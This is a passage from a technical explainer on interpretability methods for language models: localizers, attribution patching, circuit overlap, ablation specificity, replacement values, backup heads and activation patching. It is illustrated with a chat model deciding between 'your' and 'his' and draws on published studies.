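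$$t = \frac{\bar{a}_P - \bar{a}_N}{\sqrt{s_P^2/n_P + s_N^2/n_N}}$$

Here $\bar{a}_P$ is the unit's mean activation on the texts that require the ability, $s_P^2$ is the variance of its activation across those texts, and $n_P$ is the number of texts. The symbols with $N$ are the same quantities for the control texts. Suppose a unit averages 1.2 on 100 chats and 0.9 on 100 screenplay excerpts, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on both. Then $t$ is 0.3 divided by 0.071, or about 4.2. The researcher computes $t$ for every unit and selects, for example, the top 1%.

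The control texts don't have to share any words or token positions with the chats, so researchers can use natural texts matched on properties such as length. Averaging over tokens can hide a unit that matters at only one position. If a unit's activation is 6 higher at the assistant marker of a 300-token chat, its average rises by only 0.02. Measuring activations only at the last token before the reply would avoid this.

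A localizer that compares unit activity in chats and screenplays gives a score near zero to units that are equally active in both. A unit that identifies the addressee in both would therefore be missing from the top of the ranking, however important it is. This comparison can find candidates for a chat-only circuit, but not the units that the model uses for both kinds of text.

The "belief" units that Jamaa and colleagues found with their story localizer mattered no more than random ones. They also built a localizer for mathematical reasoning from 100 sums with numbers between 100 and 200 and 100 easier ones with numbers up to 20. They tested it on mathematics questions with the same 11 language models, and on questions about images with 5 vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. Ablating the top 1% of units did not lower accuracy significantly more than ablating a random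 1% in any of these tests. In the text-only mathematics test, ablating the bottom 1% lowered accuracy significantly more than either.

The bottom units, which Jamaa and colleagues describe as the least active, are actually those with the lowest values of $t$. These values are negative, so the units respond more to easy sums than to hard ones and may well be useful for mathematics. In a comparison of chats with screenplays, the bottom units would be those that respond most to screenplays relative to chats. Units with $t$ near zero would be a better control. The localizer also failed in the comparison with random units, which doesn't have this problem.

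### The outlier-neuron objection

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues had earlier used a localizer to look for a "language network" in language models. They selected the neurons whose activations differed most significantly between sentences and lists of non-words. These neurons predicted recordings of human brain activity better than randomly chosen neurons did, and setting their activations to zero harmed the models' performance.

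Hanna and colleagues argue that ablating the supposed language network may have caused this damage only because it removed a few outlier neurons. Some of these neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, so a method that selects neurons by differences in activation is likely to pick them. Models also depend heavily on them, and even storing their values less precisely can severely impair a model.

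The formula for $t$ suggests a partial reply. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 would multiply both the numerator and the denominator by 20 and leave $t$ unchanged, so large activations alone don't give a neuron a high rank. An outlier can still rank highly if it responds slightly but reliably more to sentences, and a few such neurons could cause most of the damage. The results of Jamaa and colleagues suggest that outliers did not dominate their top units, since removing those units did no more harm than removing random ones, but their localizers used different texts.

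A more direct check is to ablate other units with equally large activations. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, did this in two Mamba models, which carry a compressed summary of the text forward instead of using attention. They first ablated the units that responded specifically to the token at the start of a text. Both models then failed to retrieve a fact from a 1,024-token text in all 30 trials, although they had always succeeded before. Ablating a random set of the same size did no harm. They then ablated the same number of non-specific units, choosing those with the largest activations. Mamba-2 2.7B could still retrieve the fact, but Mamba-1 2.8B failed every time. For Mamba-1, the first result was therefore weak evidence that the specific units had a special role, and the random control had not revealed this weakness.

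### Attribution patching

Activation patching measures a component's effect directly, but the model has to run again for every component or connection. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. For the connection from component $u$ to a later component $v$, the estimated effect is

$$\hat{E}_{u \to v} = (o'_u - o_u)^\top \, \nabla_{x_v} m$$

Here $o_u$ is the output of $u$ on the clean prompt and $o'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt. The quantity $m$ measures the behaviour, and could be, for example, the difference $D$ between the logits of "your" and "his". The gradient $\nabla_{x_v} m$ gives the rate at which $m$ changes with each entry of $v$'s input.

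Suppose the output of $u$ has only two entries, which change by −1 and 0.2 between "I got a flat tyre" and "He got a flat tyre". If the gradient is 3 for the first entry and 5 for the second, the estimate is $-3 + 1 = -2$, so patching this connection should lower $D$ by about 2 logits. A connection scores zero if $u$ has the same output on both prompts, or if no change in that output would affect $D$.

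Researchers score a whole component using the gradient with respect to its own output. They score individual neurons by multiplying each pair of entries without adding up the products. Hanna and colleagues point out that the method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, however many connections the model has, because the backward pass calculates all the gradients. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) ranks the connections by absolute score and keeps the top $k$. Taking the absolute value also keeps connections that work against the behaviour. Hanna and colleagues chose the smallest $k$ for which the circuit retained at least 85% of the model's performance.

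The estimate assumes that $m$ changes linearly between the two prompts, which is often inaccurate. A variant called EAP-IG reduces the error by calculating the gradient at several points between them. Hanna and colleagues warn that even these scores are better for ranking connections than for measuring the size of their effects. Some researchers set $m$ to the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output has moved from its normal output. In the unaltered model this is zero, its lowest possible value, so every gradient is zero and the method finds nothing. Using $D$ instead avoids this problem.

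Attribution patching needs more closely matched control texts than a localizer does. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), it needs minimal pairs with the same length and tokenisation, because otherwise the scores also reflect incidental changes in wording. A chat and a screenplay therefore cannot serve as the clean and corrupted prompts. Researchers can instead patch between the "I" and "He" versions within each frame to find one circuit for chats and another for screenplays.

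### Different circuits for the same task

The simplest way to compare two circuits is to count their common connections. The Jaccard index divides this number by the number of connections in either circuit:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap score is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether a low score is evidence of different mechanisms.

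Their copying task used meaningless text. A model read five random words, a sixth word, ten other words and then the first five again, and had to produce the sixth. In the corrupted prompts, random words replaced the second copy of the five. The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in The Pile, the text used to train the Pythia models. A control condition drew words from all four bands, with common words appearing more often. The rule for solving the task was the same in every condition.

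They searched for a circuit three times in each condition, with new words each time, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced the 75 circuits. They used ACDC, which patches each connection and removes it if the output barely changes. The searches took about 736 GPU-hours. Attribution patching takes much less compute, but it scores connections independently, so the top ones may not form a complete path through the model. In the four larger models, circuits of the same size found with EAP-IG, a form of attribution patching, recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC. The gap may depend on the task, since a version of EAP-IG had the best average performance on MIB, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods.

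At first, the circuits looked specialised. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words had more connections. In Pythia-1.4B, the circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on the more common words, but the circuits for more common words were only 72% accurate on the rarer ones. In every model, circuits from the same band also overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands (first two columns of numbers).

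| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Transfer efficiency | Accuracy kept by connections found in all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% | 14% |

Transfer efficiency measures whether connections found in only one condition are useful only there. The researchers added these connections to those found in all five conditions, then divided the mean gain in accuracy on the other conditions by the gain on the condition where the added connections were found. The result would be near zero for specialised connections and 100% for general ones. In Pythia-1.4B, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and 73.3 on the others.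 The same number of random connections raised accuracy by only one point.

Across the models, connections had an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in their own condition. This advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the missing activations with zeros instead of values from the corrupted prompts. But the three largest models hardly worked under zero ablation, so the test was unlikely to detect an advantage.

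In all models above 70M, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance, even though the last column of the table could suggest that larger models have almost no shared mechanism. A model can often send the same information along several routes, and the search only has to keep enough of them to solve the task, so small differences between inputs can change which route it keeps. A researcher who compares circuits for chats, novels, screenplays and forum threads, and counts only the connections that appear in all four, could therefore miss a mechanism the model uses for all four.

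Another experiment supports this explanation without relying on the circuits. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last position from one run into another. In the four larger models, the output then matched the first run's answer at least 94% of the time, whether or not both runs used words from the same band. In a smaller replication with 75 circuits for subject-verb agreement, circuits with different connections also transferred well, with efficiencies of 94–99% for the three bands matched on word length.

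The models did reach their answers in later layers for rare words than for common ones. The study also used only one family of models, did not look at features inside components, and included or excluded each connection at all token positions together. A check on specially trained models confirmed that the search and transfer tests can detect separate mechanisms, but rare and common words differ much less than chats and screenplays do. The results are a reason to distrust low overlap as evidence of separate mechanisms, but they don't make it likely that the circuits for chats and screenplays are interchangeable.

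### Testing connections or whole components

Researchers can test whether a circuit is sufficient in two ways. In edge-level evaluation, they keep only the connections in the circuit and ablate the rest. In source-level evaluation, they keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that most studies use source-level evaluation.

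Source-level evaluation can make a circuit seem to work much better than it does. The connections found in all five conditions reached 12–62% accuracy when evaluated at the edge level but 51–99% at the source level. The difference ranged from 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M to 85 in Pythia-1.4B.

The same problem could make a chat circuit seem to work on screenplays. Suppose one head sends information to a second head in chats and to a third in screenplays, and the chat circuit contains only the connection to the second head. Source-level evaluation keeps both connections, so the circuit could pass the test on screenplays because of a connection it doesn't contain.

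### Two sets of heads in Mamba-2

Jiang and Zhang found an even lower overlap between two sets of heads in Mamba-2. At each token, a gate controls how strongly a head updates its summary of the text. Some gates open especially wide at boundary tokens, such as the start of a text or a new line. One set contained the heads whose gates responded specifically to the start of a text, and the other the heads with the highest activations there. In the 2.7B model, the sets shared 13 of 254 heads, a Jaccard index of 0.03.

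The researchers ablated each set and measured the average increase in loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct token. They scored the first eight tokens of a text and, separately, predictions of line breaks. The table gives the increases in nats, after subtracting the effect of ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads. An increase of 1 nat means the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 2.7.

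| Model and prediction | Specific heads | Most active heads | Specific heads without the shared ones | Most active heads without the shared ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, start of text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, line breaks | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, start of text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, line breaks | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

In the 2.7B model, the two sets had comparable effects, while in the 1.3B model the most active heads mattered much more. The last two columns show whether the few shared heads explain the similarity. For line breaks in the 2.7B model, both sets still had an effect without the shared heads, so at least some of the effect came from different heads. For the start of a text, the most active heads no longer had a clear effect without the 13 shared heads. An overlap of 3% can therefore include nearly all the heads that matter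 in one of the sets.

The signal used to find the specific heads was also a poor guide to how they worked. Changing the input to their gates altered the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing their output altered it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. Jiang and Zhang did not find a comparable pattern of overlapping sets in Mamba-1 or in four Pythia models. They suggest that the pattern arises in Mamba-2 because many channels share one gate. Most chat models are transformers, so the result shows that such a pattern can occur but not how often to expect it.

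### Comparing a chat circuit with a screenplay circuit

To interpret the overlap between a chat circuit and a screenplay circuit, researchers need to know how much two chat circuits overlap when they come from separate samples of chats. Suppose the chat and screenplay circuits have a Jaccard index of 0.35. If the index for the two chat circuits is 0.80, the frame affects which connections the search selects. If it is only 0.38, most of the difference between the chat and screenplay circuits is probably noise from the search. Researchers should therefore extract each circuit several times, using a separate sample of texts each time.

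The Jaccard index also depends on the sizes of the circuits. If the chat circuit has five times as many connections as the screenplay circuit, the index cannot exceed 0.2, even if the chat circuit contains the entire screenplay circuit. Two random circuits that each contain a fraction $p$ of the model have a Jaccard index of about $p/(2-p)$, which is 0.01 if each contains 2% of the connections and 0.14 if each contains a quarter of the components. Hanna and colleagues found circuits of roughly these sizes when they searched for connections and components, so an overlap of 0.14 would be far above chance for their connections but about what chance would produce for their components.

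Circuits may overlap well above chance for reasons unrelated to dialogue. Hanna and colleagues compared ten tasks in five base models and found that every circuit contained all of the model's MLP blocks. A shared head also doesn't guarantee a shared computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite research in which the same head carried different signals for different prompt templates.

An overlap clearly below that between repeated chat circuits shows that the frame influenced the search. To find out whether the mechanisms differ, researchers have to run each circuit on the other kind of text, keeping only that circuit's connections. Hanna and colleagues made both comparisons. The median overlap between grammar and vocabulary tasks was 0.15, barely higher than the 0.11 between these tasks and tasks such as tracking objects or recalling facts. But when they ran each circuit on the other tasks,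 the grammar and vocabulary tasks formed a separate group, which the overlap had not revealed.

If the chat and screenplay circuits each work about as well on the other text as on their own, the difference in their connections is not evidence of separate mechanisms. If the screenplay circuit fails on chats, it may only lack the connections that read the chat markers. The researcher can test this by adding those connections from the chat circuit. If the screenplay circuit then produces "your" and "his" correctly in chats, the model probably uses the same machinery to identify the addressee in both texts, and only the part that recognises a chat is different.

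## Ablating a circuit and measuring the damage

To test whether a model needs a circuit for chats but not for other texts, researchers ablate the chat circuit and measure the model's performance on chats and on every control text. They then ablate each control text's circuit and measure performance on all the texts again, including the chats.

### A matrix of losses

Suppose a researcher has found one circuit for chats, one for screenplays and one for prose without a "you". The intact model predicts the right next word in 90% of prompts of each kind. The invented figures below show how many percentage points of accuracy it loses after each ablation.

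| Ablated circuit | Loss on chats | Loss on screenplays | Loss on prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 52 | 30 | 6 |
| Screenplay | 45 | 50 | 8 |
| Prose | 5 | 7 | 40 |

Let $L_{A,B}$ be the loss on text $A$ after ablating the circuit for text $B$. With $n$ kinds of text, the specificity gap for $A$ is

$$G_A = L_{A,A} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A} L_{A,B}$$

For chats, this is 52 minus the mean of 45 and 5, or 27 points. Off-target damage is the loss on the control texts when the researcher ablates the chat circuit. It is 30 points on screenplays and 6 on prose.

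The specificity gap uses the column for chats and shows whether the chat circuit matters more for chats than other circuits do. Off-target damage uses the row for the chat circuit and shows whether the model can still handle other texts without it. A circuit can look specific to chats on one measure but not on the other. Suppose the chat circuit only activates components that screenplays also use. Ablating it would cause no off-target damage, but ablating the screenplay circuit would damage chats just as much as ablating the chat circuit, so the gap between these two circuits would be zero. Alternatively, a chat circuit might include a component that every text needs. If the searches on the other texts missed that component, both the gap and the off-target damage would be large.

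The mean gap of 27 points makes the evidence that the chat circuit is specific to chats look stronger than it is, because the gap with the screenplay circuit alone is only 7 points. Adding irrelevant tasks would also enlarge the mean gap. For example, if the researcher added three arithmetic circuits and ablating each one lowered the score on chats by 5 points, the mean gap would rise from 27 to 39, though nothing about chats or screenplays had changed. Researchers should therefore report the gap for each control circuit separately and base any claim about dialogue on the smallest one. Here, the chat circuit is clearly different from the prose circuit, but most of its importance for chats may come from components that the model also uses for screenplays.

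### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani, who introduced the specificity gap, measured it on six tasks:

- adding two-digit numbers
- evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)"
- the John and Mary task
- multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object in the prompt
- easy science exam questions
- hard science exam questions

The five models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3-4B. For each task, Li and Subramani scored every unit on 1,000 prompts and kept the top 10% for each prompt. The task's circuit consisted of the units that made the top 10% for at least half of the prompts. They then set the circuit's units to zero and measured the model's accuracy on 200 new prompts. They repeated the procedure with two kinds of units, first heads and MLP blocks, then single neurons. They also used two related scoring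 methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

Removing many units can harm a model whatever the units do. Li and Subramani therefore also ablated random units from outside the circuit, with the same number of heads and the same number of MLP blocks. They define a circuit's necessity as

$$N = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{random}} - \text{acc}_{\text{circuit}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{intact}}}$$

If accuracy is 90% in the intact model, 70% after ablating random components and 25% after ablating the circuit, the necessity is 0.5. The random control matters most in small models. In OLMo-2-1B, which has only 272 components, ablating a large circuit for the colour questions reduced accuracy from above 90% to about 29%, but ablating random components reduced it to between 38% and 63%. With smaller circuits, ablating random components reduced accuracy as much as ablating the circuit did.

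| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's top units that belong to the task circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation (points) | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

The gaps given earlier are for zero ablation. The same heads and MLP blocks recur across a task's prompts, but few of the same neurons do.

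The component circuits found with EAP-IG are the clearest evidence against specificity, because ablating them did a lot of damage and still produced almost no gap. This was nearly inevitable in the Gemma models. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and a typical circuit contained about 24 components, almost all of them MLP blocks, so any two tasks had nearly the same circuit. The RelP result is harder to interpret. The two Gemma models had gaps of about 13 points, while the other three models had gaps between −1.0 and 1.1. In those three, ablating the circuit did little more damage than ablating random components, which left little room for a gap.

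Li and Subramani also divided each pair of component circuits into a shared core and the components exclusive to each task. Ablating the shared core did the most damage on every task except addition. For the other five tasks, ablating the exclusive components harmed other tasks about as much as the task they came from, or more. They suggest that these components may be noise from the search, or may be relevant to the task but unable to support it on their own.

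The scoring method affected the circuits more than the task did. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had a mean Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. Researchers should therefore find the chat and screenplay circuits with the same method, or they may mistake a difference between methods for a difference between texts.

Li and Subramani tested sparse autoencoder features only in Gemma 2 2B, where the features behaved much like neurons. The gap was 28.3% of the model's normal accuracy for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. Feature circuits needed about a tenth as many units as neuron circuits. Features also recurred across prompts somewhat more often than neurons did, but most of the increase came from the addition task.

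### What this means for a circuit made of heads

Researchers may define a user-addressing circuit as a list of attention heads. Leaving out the MLP blocks should make it more specific, since 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B were MLP blocks. The other three were heads, so a list of heads could still include components that other tasks use. One attended mainly to the first token of the text. Another directed 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in the John and Mary task. In a chat about a flat tyre, a head like this might attend to "I". Ablating it could then stop the model from choosing "your", even though the head is just as important for arithmetic.

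Li and Subramani did not test circuits made only of attention heads. Their RelP circuits for Qwen3-4B were mostly heads and had a gap of about zero, but this is weak evidence because the circuits had low necessity. Researchers would have to measure off-target damage to find out whether a list of heads is specific.

Using neurons or features instead creates a different problem, as the John and Mary task shows. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across prompts left the model's accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats, making the name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the template's wording, while the features that select the name vary between prompts. A search for features that recur across chats could find those for the chat template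 and miss those that link "I" to "your". Ablating each chat's own top features as well would reveal this mistake.

### Choosing the replacement value

A head's output is its average over a set of texts plus its variation around that average. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation.

This difference matters for a component that signals that the text is a chat. If its output is the same in every chat, replacing it with its mean over chats changes nothing, and the researcher will conclude that the component is unnecessary. Averaging over chats and control texts together avoids this. Using the chat average in a screenplay adds a chat signal that the text never had. The researcher would then count any resulting errors as off-target damage, although the added signal caused them.

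In the study of six tasks, zero and mean ablation led to the same conclusions. The choice of replacement value seems to matter more when researchers test sufficiency by keeping the circuit and replacing everything else. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a circuit preserved 33% of the model's predictions when zeros replaced the other components, but only 3% when values from other inputs did. One reason is that using zeros also removes the components that normally oppose the predicted word. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) suggests that results become more sensitive to the replacement value as researchers replace more connections. The value should therefore matter less when they ablate only a few heads, and they can check this easily by repeating the test with a second value.

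Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a scale for comparing replacement values. It uses a minimal pair in which a component's activation is $a$ on the current prompt and $a'$ on the other prompt. Replacing the activation with $v$ gives the dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, and a dose of −1 replaces it with the activation from the other prompt. At a dose of 0, the activation is halfway between those two activations, so it no longer distinguishes the two prompts.

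Suppose a head distinguishes "I" from "He" by two units in both chats and novels, but its activations are generally higher in chats:

| Frame | Activation after "I" | Activation after "He" | Midpoint | Dose from zero ablation of the "I" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Quoted exchange | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Zero ablation only removes the distinction in the novel, but in the chat it moves the activation past its normal value for "He", which pushes the model towards "his". The ablation could therefore do more damage to the "I" prompts in the chat, even though the head has the same function in both frames. Replacing each activation with the midpoint of its own pair would give a dose of 0 everywhere. Mean ablation comes close to this on average if the prompts are balanced, but individual pairs can still receive very different doses, especially if their two activations are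 similar.

### Hooks, floors and ceilings

Researchers usually ablate a head with a hook, a piece of code that changes an activation while the model runs. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, shows that an easy mistake in placing the hook can invalidate the experiment. In GPT-2 small, each attention block combines the outputs of 12 heads:

$$y = \sum_{h=1}^{12} z_h W_h$$

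Here $z_h$ is the output of head $h$ before the block's final matrix multiplication, and $W_h$ is that head's part of the matrix. Ablating head 3 requires setting $z_3$ to zero. The faulty code instead set a twelfth of the entries of $y$ to zero. Every entry of $y$ mixes contributions from all 12 heads, so this removed part of every head's contribution instead of all of head 3's.

Huang found the mistake in existing code and compared the faulty ablation with a correct one on a copying task. The model read four words and then the first three again, and had to produce the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and their top five heads had none in common. A simple test can catch the mistake by checking that the hook changes only the chosen head's part of the input to the matrix.

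An ablation can also do damage without changing accuracy. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's 200 addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its score. On a task the model does well, an ablation might lower the probability of "your" from 95% to 60%. "Your" would still be the model's top prediction, so accuracy would not change, but the log-probability would fall by 0.46 nats.

Huang measured the log-probability of the correct word because the model's accuracy on the copying task was 99.5%, so accuracy would have been of little use as a measure.

 

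The experiment used half of the prompts to select the five heads with the largest effects and the other half to test them. On the test prompts, ablating one of these heads lowered the word's log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 nats for random heads and 0.051 nats for random heads from the same layers.

The five heads clearly mattered for copying, but they may not have been specific to it. Their effect on copying was 0.139 nats larger than their effect on addition. About 8% of random sets of five heads had an equally large difference. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 prompts per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats, and about 27% of random sets matched it. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the difference was 0.492 nats and no random set matched it. Addition was also a poor control because the model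 couldn't add, so no head could have supported that ability.

### Loss of general ability

An ablation can harm chats simply because it damages the whole model. An extreme case comes from Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*. They studied six models that handle English, Chinese and French, and ablated individual parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) instead of activations. They trained each model further on novels in each language and calculated the importance of each parameter $\theta$ for language $L$:

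$$I_L(\theta) = |\theta| \sum_t \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_L}{\partial \theta^{(t)}}\right|$$

The sum is the parameter's total effect on the model's prediction error $\mathcal{L}_L$ across training steps $t$. The parameters with the highest total importance across the three languages formed the shared core. For each language, the researchers also selected parameters that ranked much higher in that language than in the other two. They set the top 1% of each group to zero.

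To measure the damage, they used the models' activations to predict brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language. Ablating the core reduced the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by 60.32% on average. Ablating the parameters for one language had smaller effects. In the example model, Mistral-8B, these were greatest for native speakers of that language. Ablating the English or French parameters also affected predictions for speakers of the other language more than for Chinese speakers, so the most similar control was the hardest to separate, as with chats and screenplays.

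The core ablation also destroyed the model's ability to predict text. In Qwen2.5-7B, it raised perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between) from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Random guessing among the model's roughly 150,000 tokens would do better. A model this damaged would fail at chats, screenplays and everything else, so its failure at one of them is little evidence of what the ablated parameters do.

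Cui and colleagues compared the core ablation with removing the same number of random parameters, to separate the effect of the core parameters from the effect of removing so many. However, their importance score favours large parameters, so removing random ones will usually be a smaller disturbance. They acknowledge that the control does not fully rule out general damage, and recommend also varying the percentage of parameters removed and comparing ablations that damage general language ability equally.

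Both tests would work for a chat circuit. The researcher could ablate a quarter, half and all of its heads, and check whether the model fails on chats before its predictions on encyclopedia articles get worse. If the full ablation raises perplexity on these articles from 10 to 15, the researcher could ablate random heads in an intact copy of the model until its perplexity also reaches 15, then compare the two damaged models on chats. If both do equally badly, the comparison gives no evidence that the circuit is specific to chats.

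### Compensation by backup components

Ablation can also do too little damage, because other components may take over. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports such compensation, though incomplete, for many heads in later layers on ordinary pretraining text.

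The backup heads in the John and Mary task are an example. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three main heads in GPT-2 small. The correct name's lead over the other name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, with eight backup heads compensating. Ablating the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Backup heads can make a general circuit look specific to dialogue, as can the names in a novel, which give a model a second way to identify the addressee. If the backup heads take over only in novels, ablating the main heads might reduce performance by 50 points on chats and 5 on novels.

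To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of ablating each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads $S$:

$$\text{score}(u) = \text{effect of ablating } u \text{ without } S - \text{effect of ablating } u \text{ with } S$$

A backup head scores high because it matters much more once the main heads are gone. A head that is equally important with or without the main heads scores zero. The method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen because removing them did similar damage, the ranking no longer identified the backups.

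Gong and colleagues also checked for off-target damage by removing the main heads together with the eight highest-scoring heads and measuring how much the model's output changed on unrelated text. The KL divergence was 0.14, compared with 0.09 when they removed the known backups instead and 0.24 when they removed random heads. For a user-addressing circuit, researchers would have to search for backups separately in chats and in each control text, then ablate the main heads and all the backups in every frame. This removes more heads, so the random control must include the same number of additional heads.

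There may be more than one kind of compensation. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), backup heads attend more to the correct name when the main heads are missing, while other heads, which normally suppress that name, attend less to it. Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that compensating components don't switch on after an ablation at all. In their account, these components already counteract the main signal in the intact model, and removing the signal removes the opposition. The contribution of such a component $r$ should then change in a straight line with the dose:

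$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component contributes more to the correct answer as the main signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models that judged whether statements were true. Of 81 neurons and similar units that the main signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the John and Mary task followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

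These results cover one true-or-false task and one well-known circuit, so they don't show that all compensation works this way. But if Ahmad and colleagues are right, researchers could detect compensation without removing a circuit completely. They could weaken its signal in small steps in both chats and novels, and check whether the same components counteract the change equally strongly in each.

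## Activation patching between chats and control texts

Ablation can show that a model needs a component, but not what information the component carries. In chats, a head might record who got the flat tyre, while in screenplays it might register the start of a new speech. Ablating it would cause errors in both, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model identifies the addressee the same way in both. Copying the head's activation from a screenplay into a chat can test whether it carries the same information in each. If it does, an activation from a screenplay about *his* flat tyre should make the model more likely to predict "his" in the chat.

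### Exchanging activations in the flat-tyre example

The researcher starts with two chats and patches the head's activation at "about", the last token before the answer, from "He got a flat tyre" (the donor) into "I got a flat tyre" (the receiver). If the head carries information about who got the flat tyre, $D$ should fall. The normalised effect expresses this fall as a share of the usual difference between the two prompts:

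$$E = \frac{D_{\text{receiver}} - D_{\text{patched}}}{D_{\text{receiver}} - D_{\text{other}}}$$

$D_{\text{receiver}}$ is the value for the unaltered "I" prompt, $D_{\text{patched}}$ is the value after patching, and $D_{\text{other}}$ is the value for the unaltered "He" prompt in the receiver's frame. An effect of 0 means that the patch didn't change $D$, and an effect of 1 means that it changed $D$ to the value it has when the user writes "He".

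The researcher then repeats the experiment with donors from a screenplay and finally patches from the chat into the screenplay. The results below are invented.

| Receiver | Donor | $D$ before | $D$ after | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, "I" | Chat, "He" | 3.0 | −1.0 | 0.80 |
| Chat, "I" | Screenplay, "He" | 3.0 | −0.5 | 0.70 |
| Chat, "I" | Screenplay, "I" | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.10 |
| Screenplay, "I" | Screenplay, "He" | 2.5 | −1.1 | 0.80 |
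| Screenplay, "I" | Chat, "He" | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.20 |
| Screenplay, "I" | Chat, "I" | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.00 |

The screenplay's "I" donor has the same person as the chat but a different frame, so its effect of 0.10 comes from the change of frame alone. Subtracting it from 0.70 leaves 0.60, or 75% of the effect of the donor from another chat. In the opposite direction, the chat donor has only 25% of the effect of the screenplay donor. These percentages are more informative than the raw effects because a single head may account for only part of the model's behaviour even within one frame.

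### Full, partial and one-way transfer

If transfer is close to 100% in both directions, the head carries information about the person in a form that later components can use in both frames. Earlier layers might still compute this information differently in each frame.

Partial transfer could mean that the head carries some information in a form specific to each frame, or that it works together with components the researcher did not patch. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports an example of the second kind. With one example in the prompt, a model completed abstract patterns such as ABA correctly 17% of the time. Copying the activations of all the heads in the circuit from a prompt with ten examples raised its accuracy to 88%, while copying only those of the heads that retrieve the answer raised it to 67%. If one head transfers only partly between a screenplay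 and a chat, the researcher should therefore also try patching it together with the earlier heads in the circuit.

One-way transfer, as in the table, suggests that the frames share some information but that the model uses it differently in each. For example, the head might record both the speaker's role and the character's name in a screenplay, but only the role in a chat. If later components read the role in chats and the name in screenplays, patching the screenplay's activation into the chat would work, but the reverse would fail.

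The closest published experiment concerns arithmetic. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations written as equations, word problems and Python code. They found the most important neurons for each format and kept those common to all three formats. When a model got a calculation right in one format and wrong in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction.

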